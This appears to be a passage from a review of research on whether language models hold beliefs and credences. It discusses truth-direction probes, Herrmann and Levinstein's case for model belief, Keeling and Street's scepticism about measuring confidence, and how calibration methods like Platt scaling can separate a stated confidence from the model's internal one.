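Each standard is a matter of degree, and no single one is enough. Accuracy alone, for example, may not distinguish "true" from "true and believed by most Westerners", since both could match the labels of an ordinary test set equally well. The truth directions described earlier do well on accuracy but have a mixed record on the other standards. Probes often fail on new kinds of statement, and in Ying and colleagues' test, the direction shared by all domains didn't improve the model's answers.

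Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained only to predict text could still have beliefs, contrary to a common objection, because the goal that training rewards doesn't determine how the model meets it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model meets their standards for belief.

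Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, are more sceptical about measurement. They think models may have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive, and the usual methods may fail to measure any credences that do exist. A stated confidence is one random draw from many possible replies. Token probabilities apply to tokens, not to claims. The share of samples that give a particular answer depends on the temperature, which the user chooses, whereas a credence should belong to the model.

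Keeling and Street consider the reply that a temperature of 1 isn't arbitrary, because models are usually trained at that setting. They accept that this could remove the distortion, but still see no established reason why the share of samples should reflect a credence. The reply is also weaker for models trained with rewards, because the share at temperature 1 partly reflects what was rewarded.

Keeling and Street argue that probes also fail to show that a model has degrees of belief, because the information a probe finds need not be a belief at all.

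A user can rely on a calibrated number without resolving this dispute. Suppose a model is in some sense 95% sure of each answer in a group, and 60% of the answers are right. Platt scaling or Truth AnChoring would output 0.60, which is a better guide for the user but a poor description of the model's own confidence. Researchers who want models to be honest about their uncertainty would see a problem with a model that states 60% while its internal state corresponds to 95%, even though its statements are calibrated.
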